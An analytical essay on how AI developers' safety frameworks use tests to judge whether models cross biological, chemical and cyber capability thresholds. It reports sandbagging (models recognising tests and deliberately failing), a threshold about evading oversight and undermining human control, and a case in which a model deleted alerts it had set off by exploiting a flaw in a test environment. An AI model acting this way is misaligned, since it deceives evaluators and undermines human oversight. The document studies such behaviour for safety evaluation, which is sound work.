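Some AI companies use test results to decide how strong a model's safeguards should be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a published policy for managing the risk that their models contribute to a catastrophe. All three use if-then rules. As Anthropic (2026) explains, if a model exceeds a certain capability level, the company should introduce stricter safeguards, for example against misuse or theft of the model. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and by May 2024 the other two companies had similar ones.

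Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, it has presented the most ambitious safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, without promising to follow them alone. Under either version of the policy, somebody has to decide whether a model has passed the threshold.

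### From a feared harm to a verdict

A threshold of this kind has five layers, which are easy to confuse. The table separates them for one threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm feared | More frequent biological or chemical attacks by terrorists |
| Capability thought to enable it | Giving people expert knowledge and help with laboratory work |
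| Threshold wording | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| Tests | Questions about obtaining sensitive information and fixing laboratory problems |
| Verdict | An internal group of OpenAI leaders judges whether the model has reached the threshold |

The wording names the property that people worry about, which is how much a model would help a novice. The automated tests record something else, namely whether the model gives correct answers. No novice takes part in them, and nobody makes anything. Anthropic and Google DeepMind word their weapons thresholds in a similar way, in terms of significant help or "uplift" to people with limited skills or resources. (Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it.)

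The frameworks also seldom specify how much capability would cross a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most companies used terms like "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful", and 8 of the 12 scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds. The scores reflect what the companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

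Thresholds for AI research are a partial exception. A company can observe how fast its own research is going, so some of these thresholds refer directly to that pace.

### Two proxy steps

Evaluators use a test result as a proxy for a capability, and the capability as a proxy for a risk.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes choosing test tasks that its researchers "believe are closely correlated with capabilities necessary for causing severe harm", and calls them "proxy" tasks. Some are multiple-choice questions, and others are open questions that a person marks. Some tasks have the model use software tools to carry out part of a harmful plan. There are also uplift trials, in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help.

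The same researchers give ethics and cost as reasons for using proxies. Nobody can run an experiment to see whether an amateur builds a bioweapon with a model's help. Evaluators can instead test whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on how to make a pathogen. That exam under-represents the capability because it leaves out what can go wrong in the laboratory.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out the inference from test to capability as a series of claims, much as Kane recommended for tests of people. In its example, hacking, the developer names a capability, chooses proxy tasks and sets a pass mark for each level of attacker. The developer must then show that the tasks fairly reflect real conditions. It must also defend the pass marks separately, because a pass mark that is too high would lead to a dangerous model being judged safe even if the tasks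 were perfectly realistic.

A developer could also check whether the proxies predict anything. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a numerical index of how similar two tasks are. A proxy would have to predict results on similar tasks, with an *R*² above 0.25 on new data, before anyone used it to draw conclusions about less similar ones. An *R*² of 0.25 means the proxy accounts for a quarter of the variation in the results, so the typical prediction error would still be about 87% as large as if the evaluator had guessed the average every time (√0.75 ≈ 0.87). This would be better than no check, but the standard is low for a decision about weapons. Since nobody can run the dangerous task itself, the final extrapolation would still depend on the similarity index.

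There is less evidence for the inference from capability to risk. Google DeepMind says in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that it identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets its critical levels at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow them. A path that nobody foresaw would have no threshold. And a very capable model may add little risk if its safeguards hold or if attackers can't get the materials they need. Criterion evidence would normally settle such questions, but here that would mean a record of disasters, so companies have to rely on models of how an attack might unfold. Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI, of the 12 companies, had published concrete ones, and that none had published estimates of how probable and how severe each scenario was.

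### Fixed tests or open judgement

Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. It also called for spending 1% of compute on eliciting a model's best performance, and for a sixfold safety buffer below the threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced those tests with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. According to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it did so because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one.

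In the July 2026 version of its safety framework, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead asks for strong arguments about safety, and concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

Suppose a company fixes a pass mark of 60 out of 100 questions. Anyone who sees a score of 58 can check that the model is below the threshold. But that model may be excellent at giving practical advice that the questions don't test, while another may score 70 because the questions were in its training data. Experts could use their judgement to correct both mistakes, but they could also explain away a 70 that would delay a profitable release, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether the explanation was sound.

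Anthropic's record illustrates the value of fixed rules. An October 2024 review on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) lists several ways the company fell short of its first policy. It completed one round of tests three days late and replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered better. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, which is plausible. But it could identify them only because the policy was specific, and it responded partly by making the policy more flexible.

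OpenAI uses both fixed scores and judgment. Its automated tests "measure proxies" and have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal group then makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, and can ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds, but may move one if a model reaches it and the company judges the model still far from the critical level. The company acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

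Using a fixed test to trigger a closer look seems better than letting the test decide the matter or relying on judgement alone. The test would be more useful to outsiders if companies published the trigger beforehand and had to explain publicly every decision to clear a model that reached it. The policies may still change. Anthropic revised the wording of its AI research threshold in April and July 2026, and Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

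### Why "not reached" is the harder verdict

*Safety Cases* (2024) observes that developers can easily provide evidence that a model has a dangerous capability, by having it complete a range of proxy tasks. Showing that it lacks one takes a longer argument:

1. If the model had the capability, it would have passed the tests.
2. The model did not pass.
3. Therefore, the model does not have the capability.

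The first premise does most of the work. Suppose that, before testing, evaluators think there is a probability *p* that a model has the capability. A model without it always fails, and a model with it passes with probability *s*. After a failure, the probability that the model has the capability is

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose there is a 50% chance, before testing, that a model has a dangerous capability. If elicitation is good enough that a capable model would pass the test 90% of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 9%. If elicitation is weak and a capable model would pass only 40% of the time, a failure lowers it only to 37.5%. A pass is conclusive in both cases, because these figures assume that a model without the capability never passes. Repeating the weak test adds little if the model fails for the same reason each time.

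Even a real pass is never fully conclusive, because the test is only a proxy for the capability. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low. But it doesn't think the passes make a strong case that the risk is high either. It is therefore easy to show that a model has a capability only when that capability is close to what the test measures.

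A capable model can fail a test for several reasons. Safety training may lead it to refuse the questions, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. The harness may also be poor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a case in which researchers improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using methods that included giving the model tools and letting it reason step by step. Evaluators may also stop too soon, since an attacker with months to work can try many more approaches than a company can before a release.

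Elicitation has no obvious end point, so OpenAI treats any single attempt as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google DeepMind's researchers suggest that evaluators could put in more effort than an attacker would, but they think this is probably too cautious and leave the right amount open. The right amount is easier to judge for AI research capabilities, because the company doesn't expect outsiders to try much harder than it does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that only 7 of 12 companies' policies discuss elicitation.

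*Safety Cases* suggests a stronger check, in which experts complete the proxy tasks and developers briefly train the model on these demonstrations. If the model still fails, a hidden ability is less likely. This inference assumes that such training reliably brings out abilities the model already has. Success would also be hard to interpret, because the training may have taught the model something new.

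A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. On Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, this model hasn't tried, so its failure is no evidence that it lacks the ability. There is at least evidence that models can recognise tests. Developers have reported leading models writing in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, though a model may notice a test without mentioning it. Researchers have also found that models can distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use with accuracy well above chance.

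A model that recognises a test isn't necessarily sandbagging, since it may still perform as well as it can. To sandbag, it would also need a reason to fail and enough skill to fail convincingly. OpenAI lists sandbagging as a research area and proposes that evaluators either find a way to overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model could do. Assuming a limit means evaluators don't have to trust a suspicious failure, but they need other evidence to set the limit.

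### Safety margins and "cannot rule out"

Companies can reduce the danger of wrongly concluding that a model has not reached a threshold by acting before it gets close. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that model family, describes alert thresholds set well below the critical levels. If a model stays below the alert threshold, its successors should be unlikely to reach the critical level before the next regular round of tests. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached none of the critical levels.

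Anthropic's original buffer is an example of how such a margin is calculated. The company measured progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in method. Tripling both the computation and the efficiency of the methods gives nine times the effective compute. If tests show that a model is a factor of six below the threshold, and the company tests again after every fourfold increase, the next model will still be a factor of 1.5 below the threshold when its tests begin.

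The arithmetic works only if evaluators can predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of this, and dropped the figure. A margin also can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing. If a multiple-choice exam is a poor measure of the practical help a model can give, lowering its pass mark makes the company act sooner but doesn't make the exam a better measure.

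When a model uses up its margin and the tests remain inconclusive, a company can announce that it "cannot rule out" the capability. OpenAI announced this verdict on 7 August 2026 about the cyber abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) based the verdict on internal tests and expert opinions. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold.

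"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence and is compatible with a wide range of probabilities. In the invented example above, a cautious company could say it after either test, whether the probability was 9% or 37.5%. Readers can't tell which probability the company means unless it states how much risk it accepts. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

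The verdict is still useful because it lets a company add safeguards without first settling a question that may take months to answer. Anthropic did this as a precaution when its models neared thresholds and it couldn't tell whether they had passed them. But it found that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Slower studies didn't resolve the uncertainty. A laboratory trial of biological uplift that the company supported gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

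Google DeepMind defines one of its levels as the point where a model's awareness of its situation and ability to evade basic oversight mean that, without further safeguards, "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control." Whether a model reaches this level depends on what the evaluators know as well as on what the model can do. Two teams could reach different verdicts on the same model, and a model that had reached the level could fall back below it after a better test.

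### Training compute as a legal threshold

The European Union's AI Act uses the amount of computation in training as a simple proxy for capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of such models have extra duties to assess and reduce risk.

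Developers can estimate the figure before training starts. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text that the model trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. Doubling the text to 20 trillion tokens takes it to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above.

Training compute avoids several problems with capability tests. It doesn't depend on elicitation, a model can't lower it by refusing or sandbagging, and a regulator with access to the developer's records can check it. The public usually can't check it, since companies keep the details of their largest training runs secret.

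Training compute is only weakly linked to the feared capability. It doesn't show whether a model is good at biology or hacking, and better training methods let developers get more capability from the same number of operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, though more capable, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier the same year. OpenAI seems to have made much of the improvement in the later stages of training, on a smaller model.

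The example shows that compute can rank two models in the wrong order. A legal limit set between the compute totals of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have covered only GPT-4.5. The example doesn't show the Act missing a dangerous model, because both models probably used more than 10²⁵ operations and the presumption would cover them. The Act leaves some room to correct ranking errors. A developer above the limit can argue that its model doesn't pose the risks in question, and the European Commission can designate a model below the limit or change the figure as methods improve.

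## Thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI each set two thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons. The lower one concerns novices who want a weapon of a known type, and the higher one mostly concerns the development of new weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the current wording of its thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical.

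| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it | CB-2: the model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Critical: the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment |

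Except for the last part of OpenAI's Critical level, which leaves people out, these thresholds describe what people could do with a model, so testing the model alone can't show whether they have been met. Whether a science graduate gets closer to a weapon depends on the model's answers, but also on the graduate's questions, manual skill, money and patience. The thresholds also concern uplift, so they need a baseline, which is the tools of 2021 for OpenAI and the best AI models of 2023 for CB-2. The most direct test would therefore compare a group of people who have the model with a group who don't.

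Anthropic's footnotes make CB-2 more precise than most thresholds. In them, Anthropic specifies that the world-leading specialists number in the hundreds, that the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. But the wording has changed since March 2025, when Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic introduced the requirement that a model *substitute* for experts in a May 2026 revision, which it made "to better track the threat model of concern".

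In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". These statements are consistent, since a model can save a team of experts a lot of time without replacing any of them. Still, Anthropic might have reached the opposite verdict on the same evidence if the threshold had been worded in terms of substantial uplift.

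### Testing what the model knows

The evidence that is easiest to gather comes from question sets that a program can mark. According to Ho and Berg's 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, these sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's in mid-2025.

Many of these questions test something very different from the feared capability. Ho and Berg think that the multiple-choice items in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy often resemble a science quiz. In part of another benchmark, LAB-Bench, the model must find an error inserted into a published laboratory protocol, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Models have scored nearly perfectly on most such tests. Lack of textbook knowledge probably isn't the main obstacle to making weapons, so these scores matter much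 less than they would if it were.

The Virology Capabilities Test is better evidence. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, designed it to measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory procedures, often from a photograph as well as text. The questions draw on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people seldom write down, and the answers are meant to be impossible to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model scored 58% on an updated version.

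Ho and Berg consider it unusually good evidence that a model could help amateurs if it scores higher than the experts, but they remain sceptical of inferring uplift from questions of this kind. The test covers only know-how that someone can write down as a question and answer, so it leaves out physical skill. It also gives the model a clear account of the problem, whereas a novice may not notice that anything has gone wrong, or may not know which details to mention.

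Small differences on the test are hard to interpret too. Claude Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56% on the old version, but on the updated version, which supports newer models' reasoning settings, Mythos 5 scored 59% and Opus 5 scored 55%. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right.

Other automated tests set longer tasks. On two that involve designing a whole process for acquiring a pathogen, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Nobody carried out the designs, so the scores depend on how well the marking scheme identifies designs that would work. Anthropic plans to drop a different test, on evading DNA suppliers' checks on orders, partly because its automatic marking may reject valid approaches and pass designs that would fail. The faulty tests in SWE-bench have a similar problem.

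### Expert ratings and plans on paper

In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, work through a scenario with the model and rate how much it helped. Anthropic uses a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With so few raters, the choice of experts could easily change the result.

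Experts are also the wrong people to use for measuring CB-1, which is about novices. The red-teamers found that Mythos 5.1 made errors of scale and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. A session with an expert may therefore overstate how far a novice would get. It could also understate how much the model would help a novice, because an expert gains little from explanations that a novice would need.

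Planning trials use less expert participants, and the better ones include a comparison group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the early examples. In a 2023 exercise, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack, and the researchers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. No group worked with the internet alone, so the researchers could not tell how much the chatbots had added.

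RAND, a research organisation, randomly assigned teams drawn from 45 participants to use the internet either alone or with a language model. The teams with a model did not write significantly better plans. OpenAI ran a larger trial with 50 people with biology PhDs and 50 undergraduates, and also found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" for Claude 3 in 2024 but did not specify how many people took part.

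These results are weak evidence that the models gave no help, because a trial with a few dozen people can miss a moderate effect. The models tested are also more than two years old. Even a large improvement in plans wouldn't show that anyone could carry them out. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have both the skills and the access to materials that such work requires.

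### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices do laboratory work, randomly assigning them to use either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet only. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group.

The trial rules out a dramatic effect on similar novices working under the same conditions. If the models had made the work easy, far more than four people would have finished. Even allowing for chance, the true completion rate with AI was probably below about 13%.

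A moderate effect is still possible because so few people finished. By a rough calculation, four completions against five are compatible with AI multiplying the completion rate by anything from 0.2 to 2.8, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether AI helped or hindered.

More participants succeeded at individual tasks, which provide more data. The researchers combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes the possibility that AI had no effect or made success less likely. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is better treated as a reason to run another trial than as a finding of uplift.

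If the gain of 1.4 times is real, it could still matter. Suppose a process has three independent steps and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all three is 0.4³, or 6.4%. Multiplying the chance at each step by 1.4 raises it to 56%, and the chance of completing all three becomes 0.56³, or 17.6%, nearly three times as high. In practice the steps are unlikely to be independent, since someone who is good at one will often be good at the next, so the overall gain would usually be smaller.

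A laboratory trial is still a proxy for a real attack. Ho and Berg pointed out in advance that such trials could overstate the danger by providing a laboratory that an attacker would have to find, or by setting a task that is too easy. The trials could also understate the danger, because an attacker may be more determined than the participants and have much more time. The internet-only comparison group may also get help from AI, since many ordinary websites and search engines now include it. If so, the measured benefit of AI will be too small.

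SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* calls this study the Active Site trial and describes it as the only uplift study so far that is large enough. The organisers plan follow-ups. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence about novices concerns systems more than a year old.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had no such trial to rely on when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It activated its ASL-3 protections, stricter safeguards that include automatic filters on dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model. The threshold was an earlier form of CB-1 that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the step as "precautionary and provisional" and said the company could not clearly rule out the risk because the model's knowledge and abilities had improved.

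Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes several kinds of evidence for the decision: a trial of planning to acquire a biological weapon, expert red-teaming, virology tests, knowledge questions and general biology benchmarks. Ho and Berg counted ten biological risk evaluations for Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any.

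Even with more tests, the results were hard to interpret. In the acquisition trial, people using only the internet scored an average of 25%, and Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times that baseline, or 125%. This makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores or the marking scheme. Withholding a detailed marking scheme is reasonable because it might help an attacker, but publishing the maximum score seems unlikely to.

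Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating the safeguards. Low scores would have been good evidence that the model added little risk. The high scores were ambiguous, but the tests covered enough of the process that these scores made the danger plausible.

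These conclusions fit together because the evidence needed to justify a precaution depends on what mistakes would cost. Let *C* be the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and *L* the net loss from omitting safeguards that were needed. Adding them is worthwhile if the probability *p* that the model has the capability satisfies

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

If *L* is 99 times *C*, for example, the safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Adding safeguards is therefore not by itself evidence that the capability is likely.

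The trial by Hong and colleagues later provided something close to criterion evidence, because it tested models from about the same period. Its results make it less likely that Opus 4 could have turned a typical novice into a competent laboratory worker. They don't show that the precaution was a mistake, since a moderate uplift remained possible and Anthropic had to decide months before the results were available.

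### The verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model's results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, and that it had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2.

The CB-1 half of this verdict is more a policy decision than a measurement. Anthropic had written three weeks earlier that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, and that it conservatively treated Mythos 5.1 and several earlier models as passing. It added that once suitable safeguards are in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is a sensible use of its time, but it means "treated as reached" gives little information about how much the model would help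 a novice.

The details matter more for CB-2, and most of them come from tests of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that the model rarely produced new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was badly calibrated about technical matters and made mistakes that took significant expertise to catch. Biology experts who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model no more helpful. No expert had yet rated any model at the level of a world-leading specialist. In another exercise, Anthropic's in-house science fellows tried to design a new or enhanced agent with the model's help, but raters found their plans only marginally feasible.

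A less reassuring result comes from a defensive exercise run by Frontier Design Group, an outside organisation. Five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic both concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist expertise in this scenario.

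This exercise comes closer to the wording of CB-2 than a quiz does, because it tests whether people with a model can manage without a specialist. It does not establish that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold. There were only five teams, none worked without the model, and the specialists were not necessarily among the world's few hundred best. The exercise also ended with a plan, while CB-2 covers everything up to the use of a weapon. Still, it suggests that the model's weaknesses in open-ended red-teaming may matter less when its users know how to use it well.

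The weaknesses may partly reflect the testing. To prevent refusals, the red-teamers mostly used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the weaknesses may be more pronounced in that version. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on LessWrong, raises a similar doubt about an automated test of biological sequence design, and estimates that the human participants had 2 to 10 times the resources that Anthropic gave the model.

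The reviewers still agree that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2. Their main concerns are that the verdict rests on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of its case on chemical and biological risks. The second criticism is slightly harsh, since Frontier Design Group ran one exercise, but that is different from checking the whole argument. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators who tested that model before release.

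Anthropic's habit of comparing each model with the one before creates another problem, because several modest gains can add up to a large one even if each comparison is correct. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 5 posed no more risk of this kind than Mythos 5. It then found modest gains in Mythos 5.1, and only modest differences between that model and Opus 5.5. The series also began with Mythos 5, whose verdict Anthropic had found much less clear than earlier ones. Testing each new model against a fixed standard, such as teams that include a world-leading specialist, would avoid this problem but would be much slower and more expensive.

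### Whether to wait for better evidence

Peppin and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons. They mainly argued that getting information is only an early stage in a long process. An attacker must also obtain materials, work successfully in a laboratory and release the result, and the researchers knew of no empirical study that linked access to a language model with these later stages. They recommended studying the whole process before basing policy on tests of biological knowledge, and paying more attention to models trained on biological data, which tests of a general chatbot can miss.

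The argument about later stages is still a good criticism of question sets. The conclusion that models did not meaningfully increase the risk was less secure, because it relied on the same small and immature studies that Peppin and colleagues criticised. They allowed that more capable models might change this conclusion. Hong and colleagues have since tested laboratory work directly, and their result partly supports the sceptics, but only for models from mid-2025.

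SecureBio accepts that the link between test scores and potential harm is poorly understood. It replies to critics that tests belong in a hierarchy of evidence, above arguments from first principles and below laboratory trials. Only actual attacks or near misses would be stronger evidence than trials, and investigators might still struggle to prove that AI had made the difference. A benchmark costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a trial large enough to be informative costs millions. Researchers might manage such a trial once a year, but companies release models far more often.

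Waiting for trials therefore means making most release decisions without them. SecureBio argues that critics seldom consider the risk of doing so, since wrongly clearing a dangerous model would be far worse than wrongly restricting a safe one. SecureBio designed the Virology Capabilities Test and so has an interest in such tests being valued, but the argument about timing doesn't depend on that. False alarms also do harm, however. Anthropic's expanded safeguards restrict biology research that could be used for both good and bad ends, so legitimate scientists lose some access unless the company has vetted them.

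The two sides disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is poor. Both want rigorous trials, and SecureBio proposes a way to keep each trial's results useful for later models. Researchers would record how participants used the model, identify where its advice helped or failed, and look for benchmark questions that detect the same strengths and weaknesses. If scores on those questions tracked success in the laboratory, a company could use them to estimate the uplift from later models without repeating the trial. One trial can't establish this relationship, because the relationship would have to hold across models of different ability. Because the largest trial so far had only nine completions, researchers would also have to begin with the individual tasks.

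## Thresholds for cyberattack capability

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks mostly describe what a model can do by itself, so testers don't have to compare people who have the model with people who don't. Testers can also give the model a task close to the feared attack, because breaking into a laboratory copy of a real program harms nobody.

A model counts as High, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI gives two conditions for Critical, and a model has to meet only one:

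- It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish "against hardened targets given only a high level desired goal".

A hardened target has protections beyond the usual ones, so a test on an undefended system leaves much of the capability unmeasured. "Without human intervention" excludes a model that succeeds only when an expert steers it. It is unclear from the wording how many systems count as "many" or which protections make a target hardened. The level matters because OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

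### The tests behind the High verdict

In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI was more cautious in its announcement, saying it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

OpenAI based its verdict on three tests. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model breaks into a small program or server to retrieve a hidden piece of text. CVE-Bench uses real flaws, but only in web applications. Cyber Range is a set of simulated networks in which the model has to link several steps into one attack. OpenAI considers success on all three necessary for a High rating but not sufficient, because isolated challenges follow a scripted path and the simulated networks have few defences. The tests could therefore rule out a High rating if the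 model failed any of them, but could not establish one even if it passed all three.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, but it only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on capture-the-flag. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked the necessary consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. The CVE-Bench score rose from 87% to 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, that is a difference of about three attempts in 102, which could easily be chance.

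The gain on Cyber Range was larger, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12. But a model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model with a 10% chance of success per trial would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), so a pass doesn't show that the model can do the task reliably. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed the scenario about evading a network's detection system, which is probably the closest of the 15 to a hardened target.

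The model had at first completed that scenario by exploiting an oversight in the test environment to delete the alerts it had set off. METR would count this as cheating in a coding test. It is harder to classify in a hacking test, because attackers look for ways round defences, and OpenAI calls it "realistic but unintended tradecraft". OpenAI fixed the oversight, and the model then failed. Scoring the scenario as a failure seems right, because a gap that testers leave by accident may be much easier to find than one in a real network.

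Results from Irregular, an outside security company, gave less support for the verdict. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. It averaged 72% at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 75% and 80% for two earlier models. The evidence as a whole justified a precaution but did not show that the model "hits" High.

### A simulated network with 32 steps

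The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published more detailed results for simulated networks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which covers an Anthropic model announced in April 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time on isolated expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

A real attack requires many such successes in a row. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company's network that takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Small differences in reliability at each step greatly change the chance of completing a sequence this long, as in the long Tower of Hanoi puzzles.

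Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with one from about 26% to 88%. The newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence that it had improved. Epoch AI likewise found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5 and that the April version was much better at developing exploits, which are working techniques for taking advantage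 of a flaw. Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models did not show this gap because both scored near the maximum.

AISI's networks test fairly well whether a model can work without human help, but they hardly test whether it can attack a hardened target. The model starts with access to the network. No defenders respond to it, the usual defensive software is missing, and it isn't penalized for setting off alerts. A clumsy attack that a real security team would stop within minutes could therefore get full marks. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

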